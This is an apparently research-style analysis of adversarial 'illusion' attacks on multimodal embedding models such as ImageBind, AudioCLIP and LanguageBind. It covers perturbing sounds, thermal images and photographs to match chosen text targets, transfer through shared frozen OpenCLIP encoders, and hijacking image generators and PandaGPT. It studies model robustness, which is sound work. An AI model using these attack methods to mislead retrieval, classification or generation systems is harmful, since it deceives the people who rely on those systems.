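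The success rates for AudioCLIP and ImageBind aren't directly comparable, because the same bound allows different audible changes in the two models. At a bound of 0.005, the rates are 93% in classification and 90% in retrieval for AudioCLIP, compared with 13% and 1% for ImageBind. In ImageBind's logarithmic spectrogram, adding a fixed amount multiplies the energy in a frequency band by the same factor in quiet and loud passages. In AudioCLIP's waveform, the bound allows noise of constant strength, which is easier to hear in silence than in loud passages. Unless the perturbations are matched by how audible they are, the results don't show which model is easier to fool, or whether AudioCLIP's direct training on sounds and text makes any difference.

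An attacker who can only submit a sound file also needs a waveform that produces the altered spectrogram, and some of the perturbation may be lost in the conversion. The attack success rates for ImageBind were measured on spectrograms altered directly.

In classification, the alignment of AudioCLIP's illusions rises only from 0.344 to 0.414 as the bound increases a hundredfold, while ImageBind's illusions reach 0.913. The success rate against AudioCLIP still reaches 99%, so its illusions are far from their targets in absolute terms but closer to them than to nearly every other class name.

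### Thermal images

In the thermal test, the classifier labels crops from the LLVIP images as either "Person" or "Street". It was right for 68% of unaltered crops, so the other 32% already had the attacker's label.

The fourth column of the table below corrects for this by giving the share of originally correct answers that the attack made wrong, assuming that images misclassified before the attack stayed misclassified.

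| Perturbation bound | Thermal: alignment with target | Thermal: given the attacker's label | Thermal: correct answers overturned | Photographs: alignment with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.053 | 32% | – | 0.089 |
| 1/255 | 0.068 | 39% | 10% | 0.574 |
| 4/255 | 0.165 | 87% | 81% | 0.868 |
| 8/255 | 0.284 | 100% | 100% | 0.924 |
| 16/255 | 0.421 | 100% | 100% | 0.955 |
| 32/255 | 0.558 | 100% | 100% | 0.969 |

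With perturbations of up to 1/255, the thermal attack makes about one in ten correct classifications wrong, while the attack on photographs succeeds 93% of the time. At 8/255, the thermal attack succeeds on every image, so the classifier labels every person as a street and vice versa.

The attack's complete success on thermal images at 8/255 is less impressive than it looks because the classifier barely separates the correct label from the wrong one. Unaltered thermal images have a mean alignment of 0.076 with the correct label and 0.053 with the wrong one, a difference of only about 0.02. The standard deviation for the correct label is 0.04, about twice that difference. For photographs, the difference is 0.20. The thermal results do show that an attacker can reverse the classifier's decisions, but the classifier gets a third of unaltered images wrong, so it would be a poor choice for finding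 pedestrians even without an attack.

It may then seem odd that the attack fails on 13% of images at 4/255, when the target's alignment has risen by 0.11, five times the mean lead. The likely reason is that the two labels are both short English words and their embeddings may be close together, so an image that moves towards one also moves towards the other. Let ρ be the cosine between the labels. If the attack raises the target's similarity by Δ and changes nothing else that affects the other label, the target's lead grows by

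$$(1-\rho)\,\Delta$$

If ρ = 0.8, for example, raising the similarity with the target label by 0.11 would narrow its gap to the correct label by only 0.022, which is roughly the average gap. An attacker who knew both labels could also lower the similarity with the correct one, and would probably need a smaller perturbation.

Liao, Ren and colleagues (2025) later tested the same encoder in *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration*, using an attack with no chosen target. In a two-class test, this is equivalent to a targeted attack because the only wrong answer is the other label. Accuracy on 1,000 LLVIP images fell from 80.0% without an attack to 17.5% at 2/255 and 15.4% at 8/255. They call this "decent robustness", although both results are far below the 50% expected from guessing. Their attack left 154 of the 1,000 images correctly classified at 8/255,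 whereas Zhang and colleagues' attack left none of 100. That difference is too large for chance, so it probably comes from the attack, the crops or the wording of the labels.

The clean accuracies also differ by more than sampling would explain. Girdhar and colleagues reported 63.4% for this encoder. They used four words for a person, including "man" and "woman", and five for the background, including "car" and "tree", while Zhang and colleagues used one word for each. When one label leads by only 0.02, a change of wording can easily decide which label wins. A success rate on thermal images therefore depends on the particular pair of label texts as much as on the encoder.

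Zhang and colleagues state in their instructions for repeating the experiments that adversarial alignment can be made significantly closer than any organic alignment, whatever the source and target modality. Their data support this for ImageBind when the bound is large enough. At a bound of 1/255, the thermal illusions are still further from their targets than unaltered images are from the correct labels. At 0.005, the sound illusions only equal the organic level in classification and fall short of it in retrieval. The results include no organic baseline for AudioCLIP's sounds. All four experiments use text targets, so they can't establish the claim for every target modality.

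### Why thermal illusions stay further from their targets

At 16/255, photographs reach an alignment of 0.955 and thermal images only 0.421. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that this is because thermal images start further from their targets and because they have one channel instead of three, which leaves fewer values to change.

How close an input starts to its target explains very little about how close it ends up. Thermal images start only 0.036 lower than photographs but end 0.53 lower. AudioSet sounds start lower still, at 0.011, but reach 0.913 at the largest bound. In AudioCLIP, AudioCaps recordings start slightly closer to their targets than photographs do (0.083 against 0.067), but at the largest bounds they reach only 0.487, compared with 0.807 for the photographs. The bounds for sounds and images are on different scales, so these comparisons are loose, but they give no sign that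 inputs that start farther from their targets also end farther away.

The number of channels could explain part of the difference. A thermal image has 50,176 values, a third as many as a photograph. Zhang and colleagues put the shortfall at 2 × 255 × 255 values, but ImageBind's images are 224 pixels wide and high, so it should be 2 × 224 × 224, or 100,352. If each value had the same effect, the rise in alignment would be about a third as large for thermal images. At 1/255 it is more than 30 times smaller, 0.015 compared with 0.485. The missing channels would account for a factor of three, leaving a factor of about 11 unexplained.

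Larger bounds lead to the same conclusion. In the linear approximation, tripling the bound should make up for having a third of the values. But thermal images reach an alignment of only 0.558 at 32/255, while photographs reach 0.924 at 8/255. ImageBind's spectrograms also have one channel, and a two-second clip has about 25,600 values, half as many as a thermal image. Sounds still reach alignments above 0.9, so having one channel doesn't in itself keep illusions far from their targets.

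Most of the difference probably comes from the thermal encoder. It was trained on a narrow set of street scenes, so it may respond only weakly to the small patterns that an attacker adds, or it may place all its inputs far from most text. Nobody seems to have tested either possibility. The thermal attack may also have run for fewer steps, which would lower alignment. The instructions for repeating the experiments allow about 1.5 hours of computing for thermal images and 32 hours for photographs, and they mention 7,500 steps only for photographs and sounds. The times don't prove that the thermal attack used fewer steps, because the thermal encoder is much smaller and therefore faster.

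A researcher could isolate the effect of the channels by attacking photographs with a perturbation that is identical in red, green and blue, which leaves 50,176 free values, as in a thermal image. If alignment still came close to 0.95, the number of channels would hardly matter.

### Depth and motion

No one seems to have published a targeted attack on ImageBind's depth or motion encoder. Zhang and colleagues attacked only photographs, sounds and thermal images. In the broader robustness tests of 2025, Liao and colleagues left out both depth and motion, and *RLBind* covers LanguageBind's image, sound, thermal and video encoders but not its depth encoder.

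Older attacks on depth prediction target a different kind of system. *Targeted Adversarial Perturbations for Monocular Depth Prediction* (2020) describes small changes to a colour photograph that make a network predict the wrong distances, so that a car ahead disappears from the predicted depth map. An illusion against ImageBind's depth encoder would instead alter the depth map itself so that its embedding matched, say, that of the text "a bathroom".

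Depth maps have the same one-channel format and 224 by 224 size as thermal images, so the attacker would again have 50,176 values to adjust, or 49 for each dimension of the embedding. The encoder is public and has usable gradients, so the attack on thermal images would run on depth maps with almost no changes and would likely work at least some of the time.

The shared format is much less useful for predicting how large a perturbation the attack would need. The thermal results show that two encoders can respond very differently to the same bound, by a factor far greater than the number of channels would predict. Girdhar and colleagues gave the depth encoder half the width of the thermal one and trained it on indoor scenes, with a different temperature in the contrastive loss. The usual depth test also has ten classes instead of two, so the target has to outscore nine others. One of the ten,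 "other", covers 18 kinds of room, and the classifier uses whichever of the 18 names is closest, so an attacker targeting that label could aim for any of them.

For depth maps, the effect of the bound also depends on distance. Disparity is inversely related to distance, so the same change in disparity moves a distant object by more metres than a near one. If a surface one metre away has a disparity of 1, a reduction of 16/255 would move it back by about 7 centimetres. The same reduction would move a surface from four metres away to 5.3 metres. Whether people would notice the change depends on whether they look at the depth map as a grey picture or rely on the distances in it.

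The thermal results are an even weaker guide to motion data. A five-second clip has six tracks of 2,000 readings each, or 12,000 values, and goes through a different kind of transformer. With about 12 values for each dimension of the embedding, an attacker would still have some freedom. But accelerometer and gyroscope readings are in different physical units and have no pixel range, so a bound such as 8/255 has no obvious equivalent. People also don't normally look at these readings, so a researcher would first have to define an unnoticeable change, for example as one smaller than the sensor's noise.

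## Why a false match reaches modality pairs that were never trained together

ImageBind's training never paired text with sounds or thermal images, yet attackers can alter either to match any text they choose. This has little to do with the anchor, because an attacker can push a sound's embedding onto a sentence's embedding in almost any pair of encoders. It is a much stronger claim that the altered sound then also matches the pictures, depth maps and other recordings that belong with the sentence. That depends on how the developers built the joint space, and there is less evidence for it.

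### Reaching the target needs no anchor

Once encoded, the target sentence is just a vector of 1,024 numbers. All the gradients come from the input's encoder. The attacker could replace the target vector with a random direction and run the same steps.

A sound encoder trained without pictures or text could happen to output vectors of 1,024 numbers, the same length as the text vectors. Its vector for a bark would be unrelated to the text vector for "dog", so a zero-shot classifier would label unaltered sounds no better than chance. An attacker could still alter the bark until its vector lay close to the text vector for "a classical concert". The classifier would then choose "a classical concert", because it picks the label whose text vector is nearest to the sound's vector. A high attack success rate on an untrained pair is therefore not evidence of emergent alignment.

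*Unaligning Everything* (2024) describes a procedure of this kind, which matches embeddings without a classifier. The paper uses ImageBind as a classifier only to check the results. In one example, pairs of strawberry and cauliflower pictures end up associated with three different texts. The paper presents the procedure as fundamentally different from an adversarial attack because it exploits nothing specific to a classifier. But by Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's definition, an altered picture that still looks like the original and collides with a chosen text is an illusion, whatever its maker's purpose.

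The input's encoder must be able to produce vectors near the target. An encoder trained to place sounds near pictures might not map any input near a sentence. The sound encoder can do so, since altered recordings reached alignments above 0.9 with text. Thermal images reached at most 0.56, and it is unclear whether a larger perturbation would bring them closer.

### What a match with a third modality requires

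Suppose an attacker aligns a photograph of a violin with the sentence "a dog barking", and the victim's application uses the photograph's embedding to search a collection of recordings. The application will return a bark if four things hold:

1. The photograph's embedding lies close to the sentence's embedding.
2. The sentence's embedding is closer to barks than to other recordings.
3. The part of the photograph's embedding that does not point towards the sentence does not favour other recordings enough to change the order.
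4. The application ranks recordings by cosine similarity, whatever the modality of the query.

The attack sets the photograph's position in the embedding space, and a plain similarity search ignores the query's modality. But ImageBind's training never compared sentences with audio recordings, so the sentence and the barks are linked only through images, the anchor modality that both the text and audio encoders learned to match.

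ImageBind trained on photographs paired with sounds, but the altered photograph's embedding is no longer near those of violin pictures. It is now near the sentence's embedding, so its matches with recordings depend on how ImageBind relates text to sound, a pair it never trained on. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov mistakenly say that ImageBind never trained on images with sounds, which would make images and sounds the untrained pair instead.

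### Why two close pairs do not make a third

One intuitive explanation of emergent alignment is that the word "dog" and the sound of barking both lie near dog pictures, so they must lie near each other. This reasoning relies on the triangle inequality. On a map, two houses within a kilometre of the same church are at most two kilometres apart. Similarly, the angle between two vectors is at most the sum of their angles with a third.

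The trouble is that organic pairs are not close. An alignment of 0.29, the average for photographs and their labels, is an angle of 73 degrees. Two steps of 73 degrees can lead 146 degrees away, to a cosine of −0.83. For a text *t*, a sound *s* and an image *i*, all scaled to length 1, the exact relation is

$$t\cdot s=(t\cdot i)(s\cdot i)+\sqrt{1-(t\cdot i)^2}\,\sqrt{1-(s\cdot i)^2}\,\cos\varphi$$

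where φ is the angle between the parts of *t* and *s* that are perpendicular to the image. If both have a cosine of 0.29 with the image, this becomes 0.084 + 0.916 cos φ, which can be anything from −0.83 to 1. To guarantee even a positive cosine between text and sound, the two angles must add up to less than 90 degrees, for example with two similarities above 0.71. No organic pair that Zhang and colleagues measured in ImageBind comes anywhere near that on average.

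If the perpendicular parts were unrelated, the text and the sound would have a cosine of 0.084, but the average for AudioCaps recordings and their captions is 0.214. Nobody seems to have published how closely ImageBind aligns sounds with pictures, so 0.29 is only a guess for that side. Still, unless sounds align with pictures far better than text does, a single shared image cannot explain the match between captions and recordings.

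### How many images fix one direction

Training compares each kind of input with a great many images, and this constrains its direction far more than one image could. Suppose that a sound *s* and a text *t* have the same similarity with every image, apart from a constant *c*:

$$s\cdot i_k=t\cdot i_k+c\qquad\text{for every image } i_k$$

Subtracting this equation for one image from the equation for another removes the constant:

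$$(s-t)\cdot(i_k-i_l)=0$$

So *s* − *t* is at right angles to every difference between two images. If these differences extend in all 1,024 dimensions, the only vector at right angles to all of them is zero, and *s* must equal *t*. A set of 1,025 sufficiently varied images is enough to guarantee this, whereas a single image leaves the vector almost entirely undetermined. The argument doesn't require any of the similarities to be high. It also holds with the constant *c* included, which matters because the contrastive loss doesn't change when a constant is added to all the similarities of one input.

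Real training only approximates this. ImageBind's training matched each recording with frames from its own video and contrasted it with frames from the rest of the batch. But the encoder gives similar barks similar vectors, so barks were collectively matched with many different pictures of dogs. OpenCLIP's training had already matched the word "dog" with its own large collection of dog pictures. A bark contains no information about the sofa in the background, so sound and text capture only some of the same differences between images. That may be enough to tell a dog from a violin but not one dog from another, which would fit ImageBind's fairly good accuracy on broad classes of sound and its poor accuracy at finding a particular recording.

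The argument does not limit how far *s* and *t* can differ along a direction in which the images do not vary, so a modality gap is still possible.

Girdhar and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but several of their experiments with smaller versions of ImageBind fit it. In one, they heavily distorted the video frames while training the sound encoder, and accuracy on ESC-50, a test with 50 classes of everyday sounds, fell from 56.7% to 22.6%. The test compares sounds with text and uses no images, so the drop must have come from the distorted frames used in training. In another experiment, they took the sound and the frames from different moments of the same clip, and accuracy fell only to 55.7%. The sound encoder evidently needs frames that show what the clip is about, even if they don't show the moment when the sound occurs.

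The ImageBind paper also replaced the image encoder with DeiT, which was trained on ImageNet's class labels, and trained new text, sound and depth encoders to match it. DeiT scored 74.4% on ImageNet, but the resulting model scored only 25.0% on ESC-50, a sound classification benchmark. DINO, an image encoder trained without labels, gave better results on both sound and depth. An image encoder can therefore classify pictures well and still connect the other modalities poorly. The experiment changed the text encoder as well as the image encoder, so it can't show whether the problem was in matching text to images or in matching sound and depth to images.

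The connection through images is also much weaker than direct training. MSR-VTT is a collection of captioned videos, so the same captions can be used to search either the pictures or the soundtracks. ImageBind was trained on images paired with text, and it ranked the right video first for 36.1% of captions when searching the pictures. This fell to 6.8% when it searched the soundtracks alone, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Part of the difference is probably due to the captions, since people who describe a video mostly write about what they see.

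Vectors can have the same meaning across modalities without an anchor. AudioCLIP trained all three of its pairs directly, and an illusion against it could also match a third modality.

### What an illusion inherits from its target

How much of the target's meaning passes to the altered input can be worked out exactly. Let *x* be the embedding of the illusion and *t* that of the target, both of length 1, with an angle θ between them. Any such *x* can be split into a part along *t* and a part at right angles to it:

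$$x=\cos\theta\;t+\sin\theta\;u$$

Here *u* is the residual direction, a vector of length 1 perpendicular to *t*. For any third embedding *z*, such as that of a recording, it follows that

$$x\cdot z=\cos\theta\,(t\cdot z)+\sin\theta\,(u\cdot z)$$

The illusion's similarity to any other embedding in the space is therefore the target's similarity to that embedding multiplied by cos θ, plus a contribution from the residual. This formula holds whichever modality the other embedding comes from.

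For photographs altered by up to 16/255, the mean alignment with the target is 0.955, which is an angle of 17 degrees. An embedding at that angle is the sum of 0.955 times the target and 0.297 times a residual perpendicular to it. Suppose the target sentence has a cosine of 0.21 with a bark and 0.02 with a recording of rain. If the residual has a cosine of zero with both sounds, the altered photograph's cosines with them are 0.20 and 0.02, so it matches the bark over the rain by almost the same margin as the sentence does.

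The residual need not be neutral. In principle, *u*·*z* for the bark could lie anywhere between −0.98 and 0.98, which would put the photograph's cosine with the bark between −0.09 and 0.49. So even a 17-degree angle guarantees nothing in the worst case. What matters for ranking is whether the residual favours the wrong recording *z*′ over the right one *z* by more than the target's lead allows. The bark stays ahead as long as

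$$u\cdot(z'-z)<\frac{\cos\theta}{\sin\theta}\;t\cdot(z-z')$$

At an alignment of 0.955 the fraction is 3.2, so the residual would have to be more similar to the rain than to the bark by over three times the margin by which the sentence is more similar to the bark. The table gives this limit for four measured alignments and three leads, which are the differences in similarity between true and random pairs in ImageBind: 0.19 for captions and recordings, 0.10 for class names and sounds, and 0.02 for labels and thermal images.

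| Illusion | Weight of target | Weight of residual | Limit at a lead of 0.19 | Limit at a lead of 0.10 | Limit at a lead of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph, 16/255 | 0.955 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Sound with caption as target, 0.05 | 0.864 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Photograph, 1/255 | 0.574 | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Thermal image, 16/255 | 0.421 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

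Cosines between unrelated inputs suggest how far apart two of the residual's cosines are likely to be. In Zhang and colleagues' measurements, the cosines of randomly matched sounds and texts had a standard deviation of 0.05 to 0.07. If the residual is related to recordings just as randomly, the difference between two of its cosines has a standard deviation of about 0.07 to 0.10. A difference of 0.61 is then practically impossible and one of 0.32 is rare, but one of 0.06 is common. A photograph altered at full strength should therefore match broadly the same recordings as the target. One altered by only 1/255 would lose some of those matches, and the target's small differences in similarity to thermal images would not carry over reliably even at full strength.

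The residual matters more in a large collection, because the best match may score only slightly higher than the next best. Ten recordings of barking may differ by only 0.01 or 0.02 in their similarity to the sentence, so the residual can easily reorder them. The altered photograph would still retrieve a recording of barking, but often not the one the sentence would have retrieved.

The residual also isn't really random. It might contain some of the original photograph, which would favour recordings of violins. Akbarian and colleagues' results allow a rough check. Their illusions had a mean cosine of 0.72 with the target and 0.11 with the unaltered photograph. An unrelated text has a cosine of about 0.09 with a photograph, so the part along the target accounts for roughly 0.06 of the 0.11. Dividing the remaining 0.05 by the residual's weight of 0.69 gives a cosine of about 0.07 between the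 residual and the original photograph. This estimate combines averages from two studies, but it suggests that the residual contains little of the original photograph.

Another part of the residual may come from the modality gap. If this part is a shift shared by all photographs, it could raise or lower their similarity with all recordings by about the same amount, which would leave the order of the recordings unchanged. In a collection that mixes recordings with pictures, however, the shift could cause one kind of item to rank above the other.

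Girdhar and colleagues showed that a search using the sum of two embeddings can retrieve images that match both. They averaged the embeddings of a picture of fruit and a recording of birdsong, searched with the result, and retrieved images of birds surrounded by fruit. They chose their examples to illustrate the effect and did not measure how often it occurs. An illusion at an alignment of 0.71 resembles such a mixture because it gives equal weight to its target and its residual, although the residual may not mean anything.

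An illusion also inherits its target's weaknesses. Even a perfect illusion, with *x* = *t*, would find recordings only as well as the target sentence does. With genuine AudioCaps captions as queries, ImageBind ranks the right recording first less than 10% of the time, and a photograph aligned with one of these captions should do about the same. An attacker who wants the system to retrieve one particular recording would do better to use that recording as the target, which makes the link between text and sound unnecessary. Inheriting the target's matches in other modalities is useful mainly when the attacker doesn't know which modality the application will compare the input with, and any item of the right kind will do.

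### Which links have measurements behind them

Zhang and colleagues measured attacks on two pairs of modalities that were never trained together, sounds with text and thermal images with text. Both attacks succeed every time or nearly every time when the perturbation is large enough. But the wrong answers competing with the target were also texts, so these tests show only that the altered inputs can reach a text vector, not whether an input aligned with a text also matches a third modality.

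Zhang and colleagues argue that an image aligned with a text would also mislead an application that outputs a third modality, sound, but they report no experiment that tests this. Both versions of their work do include examples in which they altered a recording to match a text and then generated pictures from it, and the pictures reflected the text's meaning. They give no success rates for these examples, which depend on the link between text and images that OpenCLIP learned from billions of training pairs.

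In another example from 2023, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov altered a sound and classified it by comparing its embedding with the average embedding of each ImageNet class. Again, this is a single example with no success rate. ImageBind was also trained on pairs of sounds and images, so the example does not show how well a match carries over to modalities that were never trained together.

ImageBind may match text to unaltered sound better in these tests than it would elsewhere. AudioCaps takes its recordings from AudioSet, and ImageBind was trained on about two million AudioSet clips. Its training data may therefore have included some of the test recordings, paired with their video frames but never with their captions. On Clotho, whose recordings come from a different source, ImageBind matched captions to the right recording less often, though Clotho also has more recordings to choose from.

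A simple, direct test would be to perturb 100 photographs so that their embeddings align with those of 100 AudioCaps captions, then search the recordings three times, using the captions, the altered photographs and the unaltered photographs as queries. If the altered photographs take on the captions' meaning, they should retrieve the right recordings about as often as the captions do. Repeating the search at several perturbation bounds would show how quickly the ranking worsens as the residual grows.

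### Illusions computed on OpenCLIP

The strongest evidence about the anchor comes from testing whether illusions made for one model fool another. Zhang and colleagues computed photograph illusions on several encoders, using a perturbation limit of 16/255 and 300 steps of gradient descent, and gave them to zero-shot classifiers built on the others. OpenCLIP appears twice, once with a Vision Transformer (ViT) image encoder and once with a ResNet-50, an older type of network. The AudioCLIP version is a checkpoint saved before its training was finished.

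| Illusions computed on | ImageBind | OpenCLIP-ViT | AudioCLIP, early checkpoint | OpenCLIP-ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | – | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenCLIP-ViT | 100% | – | 1% | 0% |
| AudioCLIP, early checkpoint | 0% | 0% | – | 92% |
| OpenCLIP-ResNet | 0% | 0% | 88% | – |
| Both OpenCLIP models together | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |

Illusions transfer between ImageBind and OpenCLIP-ViT 100% of the time in both directions, but almost never between a ViT and a ResNet. Zhang and colleagues present the 100% rate as evidence that the attack transfers between encoders, but the two systems may share the same encoders. ImageBind's developers took their image and text encoders from OpenCLIP and froze them. If the OpenCLIP-ViT in this test is the same model, the altered photograph and the target text have the same vectors in both systems, and a 100% transfer rate is to be expected.

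The OpenCLIP ViT that Zhang and colleagues used is probably the same model as ImageBind's image encoder, but neither the paper nor its instructions for repeating the experiments confirm this. ImageBind uses ViT-H, and Zhang and colleagues don't say which of OpenCLIP's several ViT sizes they used. Targeted attacks seldom transfer perfectly between networks with different weights, so perfect transfer in both directions would be surprising if theirs were a smaller ViT. The failed transfers between ViTs and ResNets don't rule out a smaller ViT, because those models differ in architecture as well as in weights. Anyone with the code could check by encoding one unaltered photograph with both models and comparing the vectors.

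If the networks are identical, the result confirms that the anchor stayed fixed, and an attacker who wants to alter a photograph doesn't need ImageBind. OpenCLIP cannot process sounds, but an illusion computed on it has the same vector in ImageBind, where that vector can also be compared with those of sounds, depth maps and thermal images. The same illusion would work against any later model built around the same frozen encoders. If the networks differ, the result is more remarkable, because it would mean that separately trained ViTs share enough structure for a targeted illusion to transfer between them every time.

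Illusions can stop transferring when the image and text encoders do not stay fixed, as happened with AudioCLIP, whose developers went on to tune both. Illusions from OpenCLIP's ResNet worked on the early checkpoint 88% of the time, but Zhang and colleagues found that illusions did not transfer to the finished model, because further training had moved the vectors too far. Illusions computed on AudioCLIP itself still succeeded on every photograph at 4/255, so the further training did not make the model hard to attack.

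An attacker can use OpenCLIP in place of ImageBind only to alter ordinary images. To alter a sound or a thermal image, the attacker needs gradients from ImageBind's own encoder for that modality, because OpenCLIP has no encoder for either.

### What changes when text is the anchor

LanguageBind trains its other modalities against text, so the pairs it leaves without direct training differ from ImageBind's. For an illusion, the relevant pair is the target's modality and the modality the application compares it with.

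| Target and third modality | ImageBind | LanguageBind |
|---|---|---|
| text and images | trained | trained |
| text and sounds | untrained | trained |
| text and thermal images | untrained | trained |
| images and sounds | trained | untrained |
| images and thermal images | trained | untrained |
| sounds and thermal images | untrained | untrained |

Text is the most convenient target because an attacker can simply write it. In LanguageBind, text has a trained link to every other modality, so an illusion aimed at a text should match those modalities better than it would in ImageBind. Liao and colleagues tested both models on the same collection of everyday sounds, and LanguageBind classified 94.7% of the unaltered recordings correctly using text, compared with 57.1% for ImageBind. A photograph aligned with the words "dog barking" would therefore probably retrieve barks more reliably in LanguageBind.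 ImageBind has the advantage when the target is a picture and the third modality is audio.

Improving how well a binding model links sentences to the right recordings also helps an attacker. If a photograph is altered to match a sentence's embedding, anything that strengthens the sentence's link to those recordings strengthens the photograph's link equally.

LanguageBind may also be open to the OpenCLIP shortcut. According to *RLBind*, LanguageBind's image encoder is OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14, and its text encoder started from OpenCLIP and was kept frozen. If both still have OpenCLIP's weights, photograph illusions computed on that version of OpenCLIP should work on LanguageBind unchanged. They may not work on ImageBind, which uses ViT-H, a separate network.

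The choice of anchor has much less effect on how easily a small perturbation moves an input. Liao and colleagues tested three binding models with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that try to make a classifier give any wrong answer. The table gives accuracy before and after an attack of size 2/255 and, in brackets, the share of correct answers that stayed correct.

| Test | ImageBind | LanguageBind | UniBind |
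|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (photographs) | 73.1% → 3.0% (4%) | 75.4% → 7.0% (9%) | 82.9% → 4.0% (5%) |
| ESC-50 (sounds) | 57.1% → 6.9% (12%) | 94.7% → 10.9% (12%) | 70.6% → 7.7% (11%) |
| LLVIP (thermal images) | 80.0% → 17.5% (22%) | 80.3% → 21.3% (27%) | 72.9% → 8.9% (12%) |

Before the attack, LanguageBind classifies far more sounds correctly than the other two models, but all three lose nearly the same share of their correct answers. At 8/255, none classifies more than 0.3% of the photographs correctly. *RLBind* cites an argument that anchoring other modalities to text makes a model less robust, especially to noise and missing inputs. These results show no clear sign of that for small adversarial changes, since LanguageBind keeps a larger share of its correct answers than ImageBind on photographs and thermal images, and only a very slightly smaller share on sounds.

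LanguageBind's small lead on photographs and thermal images is also weak evidence for a text anchor. *RLBind* tested LanguageBind with a single attack instead of AutoAttack's set, and 19.5% of sounds were still classified correctly at 2/255, compared with 10.9% in Liao and colleagues' test. Results for one model can therefore vary more between tests than the table's results vary between models. The models' image encoders also differ in size, so the anchor is not their only difference.

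Both 2025 studies measure accuracy against text labels. They show that an attacker can move inputs away from the correct text whichever modality is the anchor. Neither study altered an input to match a chosen target and then compared it with a third modality, so the prediction that false matches to text targets transfer better to other modalities in LanguageBind still rests on the embedding geometry and the model's accuracy with unaltered inputs.

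## When an illusion controls generated images and text

An illusion fools a classifier or a search engine if its target ranks first. A generator builds a new picture or sentence from the embedding, any part of which can affect the result. Illusions can also control generators, but they succeed less often and need to match the target more closely.

### How BindDiffusion and PandaGPT use an embedding

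BindDiffusion generates images from ImageBind embeddings using a type of decoder called unCLIP. In *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues trained this type of decoder to reverse CLIP's image encoder. Given the embedding of an image, the decoder generates an image with similar content.

The decoder is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step until a picture remains. Ramesh and colleagues feed the embedding into every step in two ways. They add a projection of it to the vector that encodes the step number, and they convert it into four tokens that the network reads alongside any caption. In 10% of training examples they blanked out the embedding, so the network also learned to draw without one. During generation, the decoder makes both predictions and exaggerates the difference between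 them:

$$\hat n=n_{\text{without}}+s\,(n_{\text{with}}-n_{\text{without}}),\qquad s>1$$

Here *n* is the network's estimate of the noise to remove and *s* is the strength of the exaggeration. The exaggeration makes the picture follow the embedding more closely, whether the embedding comes from an ordinary photograph or an illusion.

Because the starting noise is random, one embedding can produce many different pictures. These pictures share what the embedding records, such as the main objects and the style, and differ in the details it leaves out. The decoder never receives the photograph, so it cannot detect a mismatch between the photograph and its embedding.

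BindDiffusion can use a decoder trained on CLIP embeddings because ImageBind's image encoder comes from OpenCLIP. But the decoder was trained on image embeddings, while an illusion aimed at a sentence has an embedding close to the sentence's, and nothing converts it into a plausible image embedding before it reaches the decoder. Ramesh and colleagues tested a similar mismatch by giving their decoder text embeddings in place of image embeddings. The pictures were reasonable but clearly worse than when a separate network first converted the text into a plausible image embedding. Their FID, a measure of how far generated pictures differ statistically from real ones, was 16.55, compared with 7.99 with the conversion.

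An illusion's success rate may also depend on the decoder's settings. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-unclip Model Card*, that open decoder accepts a text prompt together with the embedding, and users can add noise to the embedding on a scale from 0 to 1,000. More noise hides more of the embedding, and a prompt gives the decoder a second source of information that the attacker doesn't control.

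PandaGPT (Su, Lan and colleagues, 2023) combines ImageBind with the language model Vicuna-13B to answer questions about an input. A single matrix converts the input's ImageBind embedding into a vector that Vicuna can process alongside the words of the question. Su and colleagues trained this matrix and a small LoRA addition to Vicuna on 160,000 conversations about images, in about seven hours on eight GPUs. They kept ImageBind frozen, so an illusion computed on the public encoder has the same embedding in PandaGPT.

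Su and colleagues list PandaGPT's use of only one vector per input as a limitation. The language model has to fill in whatever the vector leaves out. In one of their demonstrations, PandaGPT misidentified the dish in a video about cooking spaghetti as stir-fried noodles and gave a nine-step recipe for them. A misplaced embedding can lead to an equally fluent and detailed answer about something that isn't in the picture.

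### Pictures generated from altered photographs

Zhang and colleagues argue that an attack controls a generator only if the generated picture shows the target, so a close match between embeddings is not enough evidence. They altered ImageNet photographs by up to 16/255, used BindDiffusion to generate pictures from the altered photographs' embeddings, and labelled the results with an image classifier that does not use ImageBind.

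| Picture given to the classifier | True label first / in top five | Attacker's label first / in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 85% / 99% | 0% / 0% |
| Altered photograph | 77% / 95% | 0% / 0% |
| Generated from the original | 42% / 64% | 0% / 2% |
| Generated from the altered photograph | 0% / 1% | 64% / 92% |

The classifier still recognises the original object in most of the altered photographs, but never in the pictures generated from them. The attack therefore nearly always prevents the generator from producing a correct picture, even when the result is not the picture the attacker wanted. This fits the earlier estimate that an illusion's embedding retains little of the original photograph.

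The 64% success rate probably understates how often a person would recognise the target. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, many of them hard to tell apart, such as breeds of dog. If the target is one breed and the picture shows a similar one, the attack counts as a failure in the 64% figure but may still count as a success in the top-five figure of 92%.

In 2025, Akbarian and colleagues measured success rates of 62% and 90% without a defence. Pictures generated from the original photographs were correct 42% of the time, and the right label was in the top five 66% of the time. The team used the illusions that Zhang and colleagues had released, so the close agreement isn't an independent replication of the attack, but it does suggest that repeating the random generation step changes the result by only a couple of percentage points.

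The two studies probably used the same illusions, since their results for the original and altered photographs match. If so, the 64% success rate comes from illusions with a mean alignment of about 0.72, not the 0.955 of the main classification test. Illusions optimised for longer at the same perturbation bound might then control more of the pictures.

Zhang and colleagues also say that they evaluated image generation only on photographs for which BindDiffusion produced a correctly classified picture. After this selection, the clean success rate should have been close to 100%, but the reported rate is 42%. They may have selected the photographs from one random generation and scored another, or the table may include photographs that the selection was meant to exclude. The uncertainty mainly affects the clean baseline. The choice of source photographs should have less effect on the attack's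 success rate, because a successful illusion replaces the original content.

### Why the attack can beat the clean baseline

BindDiffusion generates images of the attacker's target class more reliably than images of an ordinary photograph's class, by 22 points. With about 100 photographs in each group, that gap is too large to attribute to chance. The target classes weren't easier either, since Zhang and colleagues assigned them at random from the same dataset.

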